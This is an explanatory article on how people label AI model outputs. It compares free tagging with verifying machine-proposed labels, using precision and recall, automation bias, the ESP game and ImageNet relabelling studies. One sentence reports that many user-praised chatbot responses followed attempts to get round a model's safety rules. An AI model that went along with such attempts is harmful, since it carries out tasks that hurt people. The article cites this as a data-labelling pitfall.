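# Human labels for model outputs: asking people to supply labels or to verify machine proposals

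## What are the two ways of asking a person for a label?

In human labelling of model outputs, people judge what an AI model has produced and record each judgment as a label that a project can count, such as "cat" for a photograph, "mistranslation" for a phrase or "factual error" for a sentence from a chatbot. These people, called annotators, may be paid crowdworkers, trained raters or experts in the subject. In tagging, the annotator looks at the output and supplies the labels without any suggestions. In verification, the annotator says whether a label proposed by a machine is right. The longer names are "generative tagging" and "discriminative verification", where the adjectives describe the annotator's task and not a type of statistical model.

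Suppose a user asks a chatbot when people first landed on the Moon, and it replies, "Apollo 11 landed in July 1968, as any schoolchild could have told you." The reply has two faults, a wrong year (the landing was in 1969) and a rude closing phrase. A second program, the checker, looks for faults in chatbot answers and proposes labels for them. The question an annotator is asked greatly affects what they can record about the reply.

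| Format | What the annotator sees beside the reply | What the annotator can record | What happens to the rude phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tagging | "List every fault you find." | "Wrong year", "condescending", anything else, or nothing | On record if the annotator notices it |
| Yes/no verification | "Proposed label: wrong date. Is this right?" | Yes or no | No place for it |
| Correction | "Proposed label: wrong mission name. Is this right? If not, enter the right label." | Yes, or no with a replacement such as "wrong date" | No place for it, unless the annotator uses the box for it |
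| Choice among candidates | "Which of these apply: wrong date, wrong mission name, dangerous advice, none?" | Any items on the list | No place for it, because the list lacks it |

*A survey of image labelling for computer vision applications* (2021) describes tagging as showing the user one image and asking them to enter every relevant tag. A tagger could record the rudeness in the Moon reply, but the task doesn't prompt them to. Two people who both notice it may write "rude" and "condescending", and someone then has to recognise these as the same complaint. Verification avoids that problem by fixing the wording in advance. However, *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) reports that annotators tend to confirm the class they are shown, though asking without a proposal takes significantly longer.

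In correction, a person checks a proposed label and, if it is wrong, supplies the right one. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) showed annotators tables of greenhouse-gas emissions from company reports, with a sentence giving one value "according to the AI" and the question "Is this correct?" The researchers had actually written the values themselves so that they could control which ones were wrong. Some annotators only had to choose between correct and incorrect, while others also had to enter the correct value if they chose "incorrect".

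In choice among candidates, the worker sees several proposed labels at once. *CDAS* (2012) tested a crowdsourcing system on image tagging by having 30 workers look at each of 100 Flickr pictures and pick the related tags from a list to which the researchers had added irrelevant ones. An unticked tag is harder to interpret than a plain "no", since the worker may have rejected it or skipped over it.

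### Why people label outputs

Projects use the labels to train, score and monitor models. More human judgment usually helps with training. *The Open Images Dataset V4* (Kuznetsova, Rom and colleagues, 2018) describes a Google collection of about nine million photographs. The team's image classifier improved steadily as they trained it on more human-verified labels. Beck and colleagues warn that if annotators accept wrong proposals, the errors become part of the next generation of models.

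Scoring needs a ground truth, the set of labels that a project treats as correct when it marks a model's work. Ding, Botzer and Weninger (2021), in *Posthoc Verification and the Fallibility of the Ground Truth*, point out that researchers typically assume test labels are correct, although the test labels probably contain the same noise as the training labels. If the ground truth for the Moon reply lists only the wrong date, a checker that also correctly flags the rudeness loses marks.

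Monitoring means watching a system once it is in use. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the EU's AI Act requires that people who oversee a system it classes as high-risk be able to monitor its operation and detect anomalies and unexpected performance. Labelling a sample of the system's outputs is one way to do that, but a procedure that can record only the faults a checker already knows about is poorly suited to finding unexpected ones.

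### Precision, recall and the missing label

Precision and recall, two standard measures, make the difference between tagging and verification exact. Precision is the share of the given labels that are correct. Recall is the share of all correct labels that were given.

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{right labels given}}{\text{all labels given}} \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\text{right labels given}}{\text{all labels that apply}}$$

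Suppose the checker proposes two labels for the Moon reply, "wrong date" and "dangerous advice", and misses the rudeness. One of its two proposals is right, so its precision is 1/2. It found one of the two real faults, so its recall is also 1/2. An annotator who correctly verifies both proposals answers "yes" and "no", which is enough to calculate precision but not recall. If the reply had ten more faults that the checker missed, the annotator would give the same answers, but recall would be 1/12. An annotator who tags the reply instead might write down the rudeness, which would show that the checker missed a fault.

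Ding and colleagues built this limit into their experiment. Their task was entity linking, in which a program marks the names of people, places and things in a text and connects each to its Wikipedia page. Crowdworkers could verify, modify or remove each proposed link, but they could not add a missing one, because the researchers wanted to keep them on the verification task. Precision is then the verification rate, which is the number of links that workers verified divided by the number they saw.

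To measure recall, the researchers needed an approximation of the full set of labels that apply. They took links from two programs and from the existing human-made datasets, then pooled all the links that workers had verified. This is a reasonable workaround, but the pool omits any entity that every source missed, so the recall figures are probably too high.

Even so, the gap between the two measures was large. In the ACE2004 dataset, workers verified 96.4% of the original human labels, but the dataset lacked nearly 65% of the labels in the verified pool. Someone who checked only the labels already in ACE2004 would have thought it nearly perfect. Some of the 65% may be due to leniency, since usually a single worker judged each link from each source, and a worker who accepts too readily makes the pool too big. But workers would have to be very lenient to explain the whole gap.

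Image captions show the same pattern. MS-COCO is a set of photographs with five captions each, and benchmarks built on it had counted every other pairing of caption and photograph as a mismatch. That is wrong for a caption like "a man on a court swinging a tennis racket", which fits many of the photographs. In *ECCV Caption*, Chun, Kim and colleagues (2022) used five models to pick out likely matches and asked people to judge 43,200 of the pairs. People accepted about half. Measured against those judgments, the original matches from image to caption had a precision of 96.9% and a recall of 21.1%. Verification revealed missing labels here only because the proposals came from outside the original set, and any match that none of the five models ranked highly was still not counted.

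The MS-COCO benchmarks wrongly treated a missing label as a "no". It is easy to make the same mistake with tags. If an annotator tags the Moon reply "wrong date" and stops, the annotator may have found the tone acceptable, failed to notice it, or thought the instructions were about facts. The record looks the same in each case. Verification has the advantage that it can collect an explicit "no" to the question "Is this reply rude?"

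Kuznetsova and colleagues handle this by distinguishing three states. They had 19,794 possible classes, far too many for a person to remember, so classifiers proposed labels and people verified them. A "yes" counts as present, a "no" counts as absent, and a label that nobody verified is unknown. When the researchers score an object detector, they ignore detections of any class whose status in that image is unknown, because otherwise the detector would be penalized for finding objects that the annotators were never asked about. The "no" answers also helped in training. When the researchers discarded them and treated every unconfirmed label as absent, the classifier did noticeably worse once it had a large number of positive labels to learn from.

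To find out how much their procedure had missed, the same researchers returned to asking people for words. Two experts independently examined 100 images, looked for objects without a box, and typed free-form words for each. Software matched the words to the nearest classes in the dataset, and the expert decided whether one of them fitted. The experts named the missing objects themselves, though this was not pure tagging because they could see the existing boxes. For the 600 classes in this test, recall was 43%, or 59% excluding objects that were very small or mostly hidden.

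### Right and wrong proposals, accepted and rejected

An annotator verifying proposals can make two kinds of mistake, which are worth counting separately. Suppose a checker makes 100 proposals, 80 right and 20 wrong, and an annotator deals with them as follows.

| | Proposal is right | Proposal is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Annotator accepts | 76 | 8 (undercorrection) |
| Annotator rejects | 4 (overcorrection) | 12 |
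| Total | 80 | 20 |

Beck and colleagues define the two error rates by dividing within each column:

$$\text{undercorrection rate} = \frac{\text{wrong proposals accepted}}{\text{all wrong proposals}} = \frac{8}{20} = 40\%$$

$$\text{overcorrection rate} = \frac{\text{right proposals rejected}}{\text{all right proposals}} = \frac{4}{80} = 5\%$$

Overall accuracy is (76 + 12)/100, or 88%, which seems high for an annotator who missed two in every five errors. An annotator who accepted all 100 proposals without reading them would score 80%. That score rises with the share of proposals that are right, so if 95 were right, accepting everything would score 95%.

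The rates also determine how clean the accepted labels are. Write *e* for the share of proposals that are wrong, *u* for the undercorrection rate and *o* for the overcorrection rate. Accepted wrong proposals make up *eu* of the total and accepted right ones make up (1 − *e*)(1 − *o*), so the share of errors among accepted labels is

$$\frac{eu}{eu + (1-e)(1-o)} = \frac{0.08}{0.08 + 0.76} \approx 9.5\%$$

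In this example, verification cut the error rate from 20% to about 9.5%. To calculate figures like these, a project needs a source other than the annotator under test to show which proposals were wrong. Beck and colleagues had expert labels for their emissions tables and chose the errors themselves.

The table has no cell for the rude phrase because it sorts only the checker's proposals, and the checker never proposed "rude". An annotator can therefore have undercorrection and overcorrection rates of zero while half the faults in the material go unrecorded.

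### Agreement between annotators

Most projects have no expert answer for most items, so they ask two or more annotators and look at how often they agree. The raw percentage is misleading because people who guess will also agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}}$$

The top of the fraction is how far the annotators' agreement exceeded chance, and the bottom is the most it could have exceeded chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and a negative value means less agreement than chance would produce.

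Artstein and Poesio (2008) work through an example in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* in which two people sort 100 utterances into statements and requests for information. Both choose "statement" for 20 utterances and both choose "request" for 50, so observed agreement is 0.70. One annotator used "statement" 30% of the time and the other 40%. If each had assigned labels at random in those proportions, both would have chosen "statement" with probability 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 and "request" with probability 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42, which makes chance agreement 0.54. Kappa, which measures how far observed agreement is from chance to perfect agreement, is then (0.70 − 0.54)/(1 − 0.54), or about 0.35.

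Correcting for chance agreement matters most when one label dominates. If each annotator calls 95% of utterances statements, they would agree 90.5% of the time by chance, so an observed agreement of 90% gives a kappa slightly below zero. Verification often has this imbalance, because a decent checker is usually right and nearly every answer is "yes".

A high kappa still does not show that the labels are accurate. Artstein and Poesio remark that two observers may share a prejudice and both be wrong. Verification makes a shared error more likely because both annotators have seen the same proposal. If the checker labels the Moon reply "no factual error" and both annotators accept it without looking up the date, they agree completely on a false label. Beck and colleagues caution that agreement may overstate quality when the same suggestions have influenced everyone. A safer comparison uses blind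 labels, which come from people who have not seen the machine's proposal.

Anchoring, one of two terms psychologists use for the influence of a suggestion, is the pull of a judgment towards a value the person has already seen. Tversky and Kahneman's *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974) made it famous. In their demonstration, a wheel of fortune gave people an arbitrary starting number before they estimated the share of United Nations members that were African countries. The median estimate was 25% among people who started from 10 and 45% among people who started from 65.

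Automation bias is excessive reliance on an automated system's suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, traces the idea to research on aviation. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring software, quotes a definition in which the bias produces two kinds of error: commission errors, in which people follow a wrong suggestion, and omission errors, in which they overlook a problem because the system did not raise it.

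In labelling, an annotator makes a commission error by accepting a wrong proposal, and the undercorrection rate measures how often this happens. An annotator makes an omission error by missing a problem because the checker did not flag it, such as when they confirm "wrong date" but overlook an insult in the same reply. Omission errors show up only if someone else tags the reply.

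## What labels do people give when they must think of them themselves?

An annotator who tags an output can write anything, so a project needs a rule for which words to trust. One is to keep a word only if two people write it independently. Von Ahn and Dabbish (2004) turned this rule into an online game in *Labeling Images with a Computer Game*. Because so many people played it, the words they typed are good evidence of how people label things without seeing a proposed label.

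### The ESP game

The game pairs two strangers at random and shows them the same image. They can't communicate or see each other's guesses. Each player types guesses until both have typed the same word, though not necessarily at the same moment. In the paper's example, one player types "purse", "bag" and "brown", while the other types "handbag" and then "purse". "Purse" becomes a label for the image, both players score, and the next image appears. A pair has two and a half minutes for 15 images, and the players can agree to pass on a hard one.

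Players only have to "think like each other" and are never asked to describe the image. But the image is all they have in common, so words about it are the easiest to match. Researchers call this method output agreement because both people receive the same input and must produce the same output.

An agreed word then becomes "taboo" for that image. Later pairs see a list of up to six taboo words and cannot enter them, their plurals or phrases containing them. This gives each image several labels and is meant to get players to enter more specific words than "man", for example. A stricter version could require several pairs to agree before accepting a label, but the online version accepted a word after one match.

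In four months of 2003, 13,630 people working in pairs produced 1,271,451 labels for 293,760 images. Each pair averaged 3.89 labels a minute, or about 31 seconds per label when both people's time is counted.

Von Ahn and Dabbish first tested the labels by picking ten, including "car" and "smiling", and looking at the images that carried them. Every image fitted its label. They then asked 15 people who had not played the game to type six words for each of 20 images. For every image, at least five of the game's six labels were among the words these people typed, and the three words they typed most often were all among the game's labels. Another 15 people looked at six labels for each of 20 images. They said they would use an average of 5.1 of the six labels to describe the image to someone who couldn't see it, and that an average of 0.1 had nothing to do with the image.

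These tests are small but fairly convincing evidence that the labels were accurate and included the most obvious words. They don't measure how specific the labels were. "Car" fits every picture of a car, so it doesn't much help someone searching for a particular one.

### Why agreement favours obvious words

*Rethinking the ESP Game* (Robertson, Vojnovic and Weber, 2009) points out that a player who recognises an oak in an image has little reason to type "oak", because the partner is much more likely to type "tree", "leaves" or "green".

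*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the ESP Game* (Jain and Parkes, 2013) makes this argument precise with a model in which each image has a set of relevant words, ranked by how common they are in English. A player first chooses between low effort, which means thinking of only the more common words, and high effort, which means drawing on the whole set. The player then chooses the order in which to type the words. If a word is *i*-th on one player's list and *j*-th on the other's, they match on it at position max(*i*, *j*), once both have typed it.

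Suppose one player types "tree", "green", "oak". If the other types "tree", "leaves", "oak", they match on the first word. If the other tries to be more specific and types "oak", "tree", "leaves", they still match on "tree", but one word later.

Every match in the ESP game earned the same points and time was short, so Jain and Parkes assume that players want to match as early as possible and don't care which word they match on. They prove that putting in low effort and typing the most common words first is an equilibrium, meaning that neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. This holds unless all words are equally common. Low effort is also the best response to a partner who puts in high effort but types common words first. The model ignores players' dislike of effort, which would make low effort even more attractive.

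They then suppose that players no longer care about speed, only about which word they match on, and that they prefer rarer words. Typing common words first becomes a losing strategy, and typing the rarest first is an equilibrium if both players make the same effort. In the example, both players would start with "oak" and match on it.

Getting players to make a high effort takes further assumptions. Jain and Parkes prove that high effort is an equilibrium if word frequencies fall off with rank roughly as they do in English and the reward either rises by a fixed amount from each word to the next rarer one or at least doubles. In practice, the designer needs to know which words apply to an image to set these rewards, but the game is meant to collect that information. Jain and Parkes suggest awarding provisional points and adjusting them as more people play.

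### A player that never saw the image

Robertson and colleagues looked at about 14,500 images from Google's version of the game and found that players' answers were still predictable, even though taboo words ruled out the most common ones. Of the 496 images that players had labelled "guy", 81% also had the label "man". More than 10% of the taboo words were colours.

To find out how predictable the labels were, Robertson and colleagues wrote a program that played using only the list of taboo words. For each possible next word *t* and set of taboo words *T*, it estimated

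$$P(t \mid T) \propto P(t)\prod_{s \in T} P(s \mid t)$$

Here *P*(*t*) is the word's share of all labels, and *P*(*s* | *t*) is the fraction of images with *t* whose list already included *s*. Given the taboo words "car" and "suv", the program typed "wheels", "vehicle" and then "truck", which matched.

Over 205 games, the program matched its human partner on 69% of 1,335 images, and on 81% of the 1,105 images that had at least one taboo word. These figures imply that it matched on only about one in ten of the images without taboo words. The taboo list, which was meant to elicit new words, therefore also made the next word easy to guess.

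The labels could be correct despite the 69% figure, because the program typed about four words per image and needed only one to match, and its partner was looking at the picture. Robertson and colleagues accept that the labels were correct and ask whether people are needed to produce them. The result still weakens agreement as a test of quality, because a match no longer shows that both players looked at the image.

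As a remedy, they propose awarding points in proportion to −log₂(*p*), a standard measure of information in bits, where *p* is the program's probability for the word. A word with a probability of 1/4 would earn 2 points, and one with 1/256 would earn 8. "Red" would earn little if the taboo words were "sunset" and "sky", and more if they were "face" and "nose".

By this measure, the first label on an image's list averaged 9.2 bits and the fifth averaged 7.5. Within a single round, however, people's suggestions became more informative, from 8.7 bits for the first word typed to 11.7 for the fifth and later ones. People think of less obvious words if they keep going, but a match usually ends the round first.

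Scoring by information might not be enough to get rare words from players who are racing a clock. If the partner's chance of typing a word is close to *p*, a single guess earns −*p* log₂(*p*) points on average, which is 0.5 for the word with a probability of 1/4 and 0.03 for the one with a probability of 1/256. Players with enough time could start with rare words and move on to common ones, which fits Jain and Parkes's assumption that speed no longer matters. Robertson and colleagues also suggest making a word like "black" count only after ten seconds, or hiding the taboo words and giving no points for matching on them. They left all these ideas for others to test on players.

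### Games that do not require the same word

Output agreement works less well for sound, which people describe in more varied ways. *TagATune* (Law, von Ahn and colleagues, 2007) tried a version of the ESP game with short sound clips, and players passed 36% of the time. A hiss could be a cat, a kettle or a snake. In later sessions, players often described the same thing in different words, such as "cars on a street" and "traffic".

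*Input-Agreement* (Law and von Ahn, 2009) describes a redesigned TagATune that uses a method called input agreement. Two players each hear a clip, which may or may not be the same one. Each types descriptions that the other can see, without having to match the other's words, and then decides whether the clips are the same. They score only if both are right, so they have a reason to describe the clip accurately and in enough detail to tell it from another.

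In its first seven months the new game had 14,224 players, who passed on 0.50% of rounds. Comparing this with the earlier version's 36% somewhat overstates the benefit of input agreement, because the games also differed in other ways. The earlier version told players what kind of description to give, such as a colour or a film genre, which made little sense for some sounds. It also had no music clips, while about two-thirds of the clips in the new game were music.

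Because players used tags to talk to their partners, the 50 most common tags included "same", "diff" and "yes". They also included "no vocals", which a player might type to point out a contrast with the partner's clip. A negative tag like this explicitly records that a label doesn't apply, as a "no" answer does in verification.

Law and von Ahn also tested whether tags typed by more than one player were better. They asked people to judge the tags on 20 music clips and kept the answers of the 80 who had spent long enough to listen. These people would have described the clips with 78% of the tags that at least two players had typed, compared with 52% of those typed only once. They thought 17% of the repeated tags and 37% of the others had nothing to do with the music.

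However, each clip had about seven repeated tags, of which five or six were useful, and 17 single ones, of which nearly nine were useful. A project that kept only repeated tags would have a cleaner list but would lose more useful tags than it kept. Some of the lost tags would be variants of tags already on the list.

*ClueMeIn* (Harris, 2020) presents a game that rewards specific labels more directly. Two players see the same three to nine similar images, such as sailboats. One knows which image is the target and gives clues, and the other tries to pick it out. A general clue such as "boat" doesn't help the guesser choose among sailboats. Rarer clues earn more points, and the guesser earns more for needing fewer guesses.

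Harris had 24 students play ClueMeIn and 16 play a copy of the ESP game with the same 473 images. ClueMeIn produced 9.5 labels per image and the ESP game 4.4, though the ClueMeIn group played more than twice as many games. Ten other people then tried to match the labels to the right images. Without knowing how often players had given each label, they correctly matched 88.7% of the ClueMeIn labels and 68.0% of the ESP labels.

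ClueMeIn should perform best on this test, since its players earn points for identifying images. But a label can identify an image without describing it well. In one pair of similar photographs, the labels that distinguished them were "rocks" and "grass", and Harris acknowledges that neither describes the picture as a whole very well. The right level of detail depends on what the labels are for. Someone searching a large collection may want "rocks", while a blind user may first need to know that the picture shows a waterfall.

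### Merging tags from several people

Suppose three annotators tag the chatbot's reply about the Moon landing, with its wrong year and rude ending, and someone then merges their tags.

| Merged label | Annotator A | Annotator B | Annotator C | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong date | "wrong year" | "Wrong date" | "factual error" | 2 or 3 |
| Rude | "rude" | "condescending" | (none) | 2 |
| No source given | (none) | (none) | "no source" | 1 |

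No two annotators wrote the same words, so the ESP game's rule would keep no labels, even though all three probably noticed the date. Correcting spelling and capital letters is easy but doesn't help here. The next step is to group synonyms, such as "wrong year" and "wrong date". "Rude" and "condescending" are close enough to merge for most purposes, but a project studying tone might keep them apart.

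"Factual error" is harder to count because it is broader than "wrong date". Counting it as a third vote for "wrong date" assumes that annotator C meant the year, but C may have meant another fact. It is safer to make "factual error" a general label, with "wrong date" as a more specific label beneath it. All three annotators then support the general label, and two support the specific one.

Finally, the project must decide how to handle labels that only one person gave. A rule requiring two votes would drop "no source". That may be right if the complaint is minor, but the main reason to ask for free labels is to find things that other people miss. Someone else could check these labels before the project discards them. Showing annotators a list of existing labels from the start would reduce the need for merging, but it would also influence what they write.

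Software can do some of the grouping when there are thousands of tags. *SERUM* (2026) merged free-form labels for people's activities and goals in videos when a language model rated their wording as similar enough. It used the cut-off that best reproduced human judgments of which pairs were synonyms. Merging cut the number of distinct labels by 46% on average and made later predictions more accurate. Relying on similar wording is still risky, because labels such as "vocals" and "no vocals" are worded alike but have opposite meanings.

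A cruder method is to search for keywords. In the *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) dataset, annotators compared model responses and wrote reasons for their choices, averaging 215 characters. The researchers summarized these reasons by searching for words linked to qualities they were interested in, such as "accurate" for correctness. They describe this method as having high precision and low recall. A search for "accurate" would miss "it gets the year wrong," for example, even though that reason is also about correctness.

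People can also build the categories by hand, which is slower but works for problems nobody has named in advance. For *Doc2CI* (2026), researchers examined 385 configuration files that language models had written for services that automatically build and test software. They found 560 problems, described each in their own words, and then grouped them into six categories.

### What free labels catch and what they miss

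*WeAudit* (2025), a study of tools for people who look for harmful behaviour in image generators, cites ten earlier works for the claim that ordinary users often find problems developers have overlooked. Users can draw on experience that developers lack, for instance when a system is biased against people like them.

Some evidence also suggests that users' comments contain information a model would not find by itself. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) took complaints from real chatbot conversations and had two models revise the responses, with and without seeing the complaint. Another model judged whether each revision dealt with the complaint. Seeing the complaint raised the larger model's success rate from 70% to 89% and the smaller model's from 26% to 53%.

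Part of that gain comes from the method, because each revision was judged against the same complaint that prompted it. When a person checked a sample, agreement with the judge was weak (kappa 0.24). Don-Yehiya and colleagues got firmer results by planting known errors in good responses. Agreement with the judge was much higher (0.81), and feedback raised the larger model's success rate from 86.3% to 95.6% and the smaller one's from 42.7% to 77.9%. But a model wrote that feedback, so the experiment shows how much a clear complaint can help, but not how often real users supply one.

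Real users' comments also depend on what they want from the system. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) found that many of the prompts followed by praise were attempts to get around a model's safety rules, in which the user encouraged the model to carry out a harmful task. A project that labeled every praised response as good would train its model to go along with these attempts.

Even paid annotators looking for faults miss many, or at least mark different ones. In *Where, What, Why, and Importance* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026), 112 people drew boxes around defects in 30,096 AI-generated images and wrote a short description of each defect, taking about two minutes per image. Sixteen others then labelled the 1,151 test images from scratch. The researchers counted two boxes as the same if their overlap was at least half of the total area they covered.

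Agreement between the two groups, measured by F1, which combines precision and recall, was 0.278 for visual flaws, such as malformed text, and 0.409 for mismatches with the user's prompt. If both groups drew the same number of boxes, an F1 of 0.278 means only about 28% of one group's boxes had a counterpart in the other's. Some of this disagreement must be about where a defect ends, so the share of defects that one group missed altogether is probably smaller than the score suggests.

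People agree much more readily on whether an image has any defect. *AGIDefect-4K* (2026) reports 92.3% initial agreement on that question, with at least four annotators per image. For the harder task of marking and describing the defects, at least three people worked independently on each image. The paper warns that annotators may miss defects or mistake ambiguous areas for defects.

Chatbot users rarely describe faults. *Feedback by Design* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a dataset in which fewer than 4% of 1.02 million ChatGPT conversations contained any feedback, and much of that feedback consisted of remarks like "wrong". In many of the other conversations, users may have had nothing to complain about. But in interviews with 16 people, several said they could tell that a response was off and struggled to explain why. Others found it quicker to rephrase the request or do the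 task themselves.

Sharma and colleagues then built a chatbot interface with six aids for giving feedback and had 20 people use both it and ordinary ChatGPT. People gave more frequent and higher-quality feedback with the aids. At least some of the vagueness in the labels people come up with therefore comes from how the system asks for them.

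## What does a person's "yes" to a proposed label show?

A "yes" to a proposed label shows that the person finds it acceptable, but not that they would have chosen it over the alternatives, because verification doesn't offer them any. A person who can't tell two breeds of terrier apart may say "yes" to both labels for the same dog, although at most one can be right.

ImageNet's creators relied on yes/no checks of proposed labels to build a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. What a "yes" shows can matter a lot here, because researchers have since used the labels to train and compare image classifiers.

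### How ImageNet got its labels

*From ImageNet to Image Classification* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2020) describes how ImageNet's photographs got their proposed labels. ImageNet's creators took class names from WordNet, a database of English words arranged by meaning, and entered them into several search engines along with synonyms and broader terms. For the class "whippet", the searches included "whippet dog". The proposed label for each photograph was the class whose search had returned it.

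Annotators then checked the proposals. They saw a description of one class and a grid of photographs, and ticked those that contained an object of that class, whatever else was in them. A photograph entered the dataset if a large enough majority ticked it. The annotators never chose between labels and didn't know what the other classes were, so someone checking photographs for one breed of terrier wouldn't know that ImageNet had 23 others.

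Asking people to confirm a proposed label can remove photographs unrelated to the class, but it is poor at catching photographs of something similar. One ImageNet photograph labeled "Saharan horned viper" shows a sidewinder, a different snake that a non-expert would find almost identical. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) confirmed the correction in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* by tracing the picture to a wildlife biologist in Utah.

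Suppose annotators say "yes" to "horned viper" for 95% of horned vipers, 90% of sidewinders and 1% of cars. A "yes" is then 95 times as likely for a horned viper as for a car, but only about 1.06 times as likely as for a sidewinder. It is strong evidence that the picture doesn't show a car and almost no evidence about which snake it shows. If 20% of the search results were sidewinders and the rest were horned vipers, the share of sidewinders among the accepted photographs would be

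$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.9}{0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times 0.95} = \frac{0.18}{0.94} \approx 19\%$$

The check would have left the search engine's error rate almost unchanged.

Volkov and colleagues trained seven annotators to relabel all 50,000 photographs in ImageNet's validation set, which researchers use to score models. They found that about 12% of the official labels were wrong, even though these labels had passed the original check. The wrong labels include those on the 3.8% of photographs that contain no object from any of the 1,000 classes.

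### Choosing among several labels

Tsipras and colleagues wanted to know what annotators would say if they could choose among several labels. They took 10,000 validation images, ten from each class. Annotators can't keep 1,000 classes in mind, so ten classifiers each proposed their five most likely labels for every image. After merging duplicates and adding the official label, they had about 14 labels per image.

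The first stage repeated ImageNet's original task for each of these labels. Nine annotators each saw one label with a grid of 48 images and ticked the images it fitted. For nearly 40% of the images, annotators ticked the image for some other label at least as often as for the official one. For more than 70%, another label received at least half as many ticks as the official one.

In some of these cases both labels were right. Annotators later judged that 2,156 of the images contained objects from two or more classes. But even if all of those images are among the 40%, people would have seen a single object in more than two-fifths of the 40%. Annotators often accepted several labels for a single-object image, sometimes as many as ten. Some of these labels were near-synonyms, such as "rifle" and "assault rifle".

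Two features of the method may make the 40% figure too high. To check that annotators were paying attention, the researchers included at least five images from the relevant class in each grid and discarded work that missed most of them. This check catches people who tick too few images, but not people who tick everything. The count for the official label may also be too low. Images entered ImageNet because earlier annotators had ticked them often, and some of those ticks happened by chance, so a second count will tend to be lower. Tsipras and colleagues repeated the analysis with five annotators per image, which should have made the second problem worse, and the results hardly changed.

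In the second stage, new annotators saw each image with a short list containing the official label and the most plausible alternatives. They chose one label for each distinct object and then picked the main object. The researchers used 6,761 images, mostly leaving out those for which the official label was already well ahead.

Annotators now selected substantially fewer labels for the main object than they had accepted one at a time. Some of this drop follows from the rules. The researchers counted a label if at least two of the nine annotators selected it. Each annotator had only one choice, so at most four labels could pass, whereas all 14 could have passed in the first stage. Making people choose can also hide uncertainty, since an annotator who can't tell two terriers apart has to guess.

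The choice of main object gives clearer evidence that an acceptable label may not be the best one. For 650 of the 2,156 images with several objects, most annotators chose a main object that differed from the official label. Some photographs in the class "pickelhaube", a spiked German helmet, mainly show a military uniform. An annotator can correctly say "yes" to "pickelhaube" for such a photograph, but people would choose the label "military uniform".

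Classifiers trained on ImageNet still predicted the official label for these 650 images much more often than they would have by picking one of the objects in each image at random. Tsipras and colleagues suggest that the classifiers had learned which combinations of objects go with which official label. The models had therefore learned a choice of label that came from a search query and that people had accepted during verification.

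Seeing alternatives can also change the minds of trained annotators. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) relabelled the images in 625 ImageNet classes, then rechecked the images whose new labels left out the official one. Annotators saw the official label, the new labels and predictions from GPT-4o and one other model, in random order and without knowing where each came from. When GPT-4o's prediction differed from the new labels, annotators switched to it or added it about half the time.

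This is better evidence for GPT-4o's labels than a simple "yes" would be, because annotators could compare the labels with alternatives and didn't know a machine had produced them. But the images were unusually difficult, and the researchers had no independent answers to show whether the second choice was better than the first.

### When people prefer the machine's labels to the human ones

The same problem arises for text in the entity-linking study by Ding and colleagues, in which crowdworkers checked links from names to Wikipedia pages. The researchers collected 167,432 judgments of human labels and of links from two programs, E2E and REL, across eight datasets.

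In the usual test, a program's link counts as correct only if it covers the same words as the human label and leads to the same page. Both programs scored poorly, but workers were much more favourable. They verified around 90% of the human labels in many of the datasets, and generally verified E2E's links at an even higher rate.

Going by the reported verification rates, workers rejected or changed roughly one human label in ten in many of the datasets, so they were not simply accepting everything. A table in the paper appears to show otherwise, because its "Verified Annotations" columns contain 99.9% of all the links, and the 2021 version of the paper describes them as the set used to calculate those rates. But the columns can't count only accepted links, since they include 256 of ACE2004's 257 human labels, or 99.6%, while the reported rate is 96.4%. They probably count every link that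 workers dealt with, including those they modified or removed. The version that Ding and colleagues published in 2022 keeps the table but drops that description.

Ding and colleagues conclude that exact matching is too strict. Suppose the human label links the word "French" to the page on France, while a program links it to the page on French people. A reader might accept either, but the usual test would count the program's link as an error. Workers verified many links that led to a different page from the human label. This was the most common difference between the verified links and the ground truth, after missing names.

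The same result would appear if workers were too willing to accept what they saw, as ImageNet's annotators were when they ticked several incompatible labels. Ding and colleagues mention the default effect, a tendency to accept the option offered. Rejecting a link could also take more work, because a worker who wanted to change it had to search Wikipedia for a better page.

The acceptance rate can't distinguish between these explanations. Suppose workers accept 90% of all links and never reject a right one. It could be that 10% of the links are wrong and workers reject all of the wrong ones, that 20% are wrong and workers accept half of the wrong ones, or that 40% are wrong and workers accept three-quarters of the wrong ones.

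The same kind of worker judged the programs' labels and the human labels, but comparing the two avoids this problem only if workers find the errors in both equally easy to spot.

| Source of links (invented figures) | Wrong links | Wrong links that workers accept | Overall acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 10% | 20% | 90% + 2% = 92% |
| Program | 15% | 60% | 85% + 9% = 94% |

Here the program makes 50% more errors than the humans but still gets a higher acceptance rate, because its errors are more plausible. Something similar may have happened with E2E. It chooses pages partly by how well they fit the surrounding text, so its wrong links should tend to fit the text too.

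Agreement between workers doesn't show that their "yes" is reliable either. When both programs and the human label gave the same link, three workers usually judged it. All three verified it in most cases, and two or more declined to verify it in less than 5% of cases. But links that the programs and the human label agree on are probably the easiest ones, and workers who are all lenient will also agree with one another.

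Similarly, Tsipras and colleagues found that annotators accepted the best image classifiers' predictions almost as often as ImageNet's official labels. They took this partly as good news about the classifiers, but also as a sign that non-experts may no longer be able to tell whether a higher ImageNet score reflects a real improvement.

Both explanations of the entity-linking result are probably partly right. Exact matching clearly rejects some reasonable links, but the study doesn't show how much of the programs' higher score comes from reasonable links and how much from lenient workers. Showing workers the human link and the program's link side by side, without saying which was which, would have better tested which was more accurate.

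### What the control task can settle

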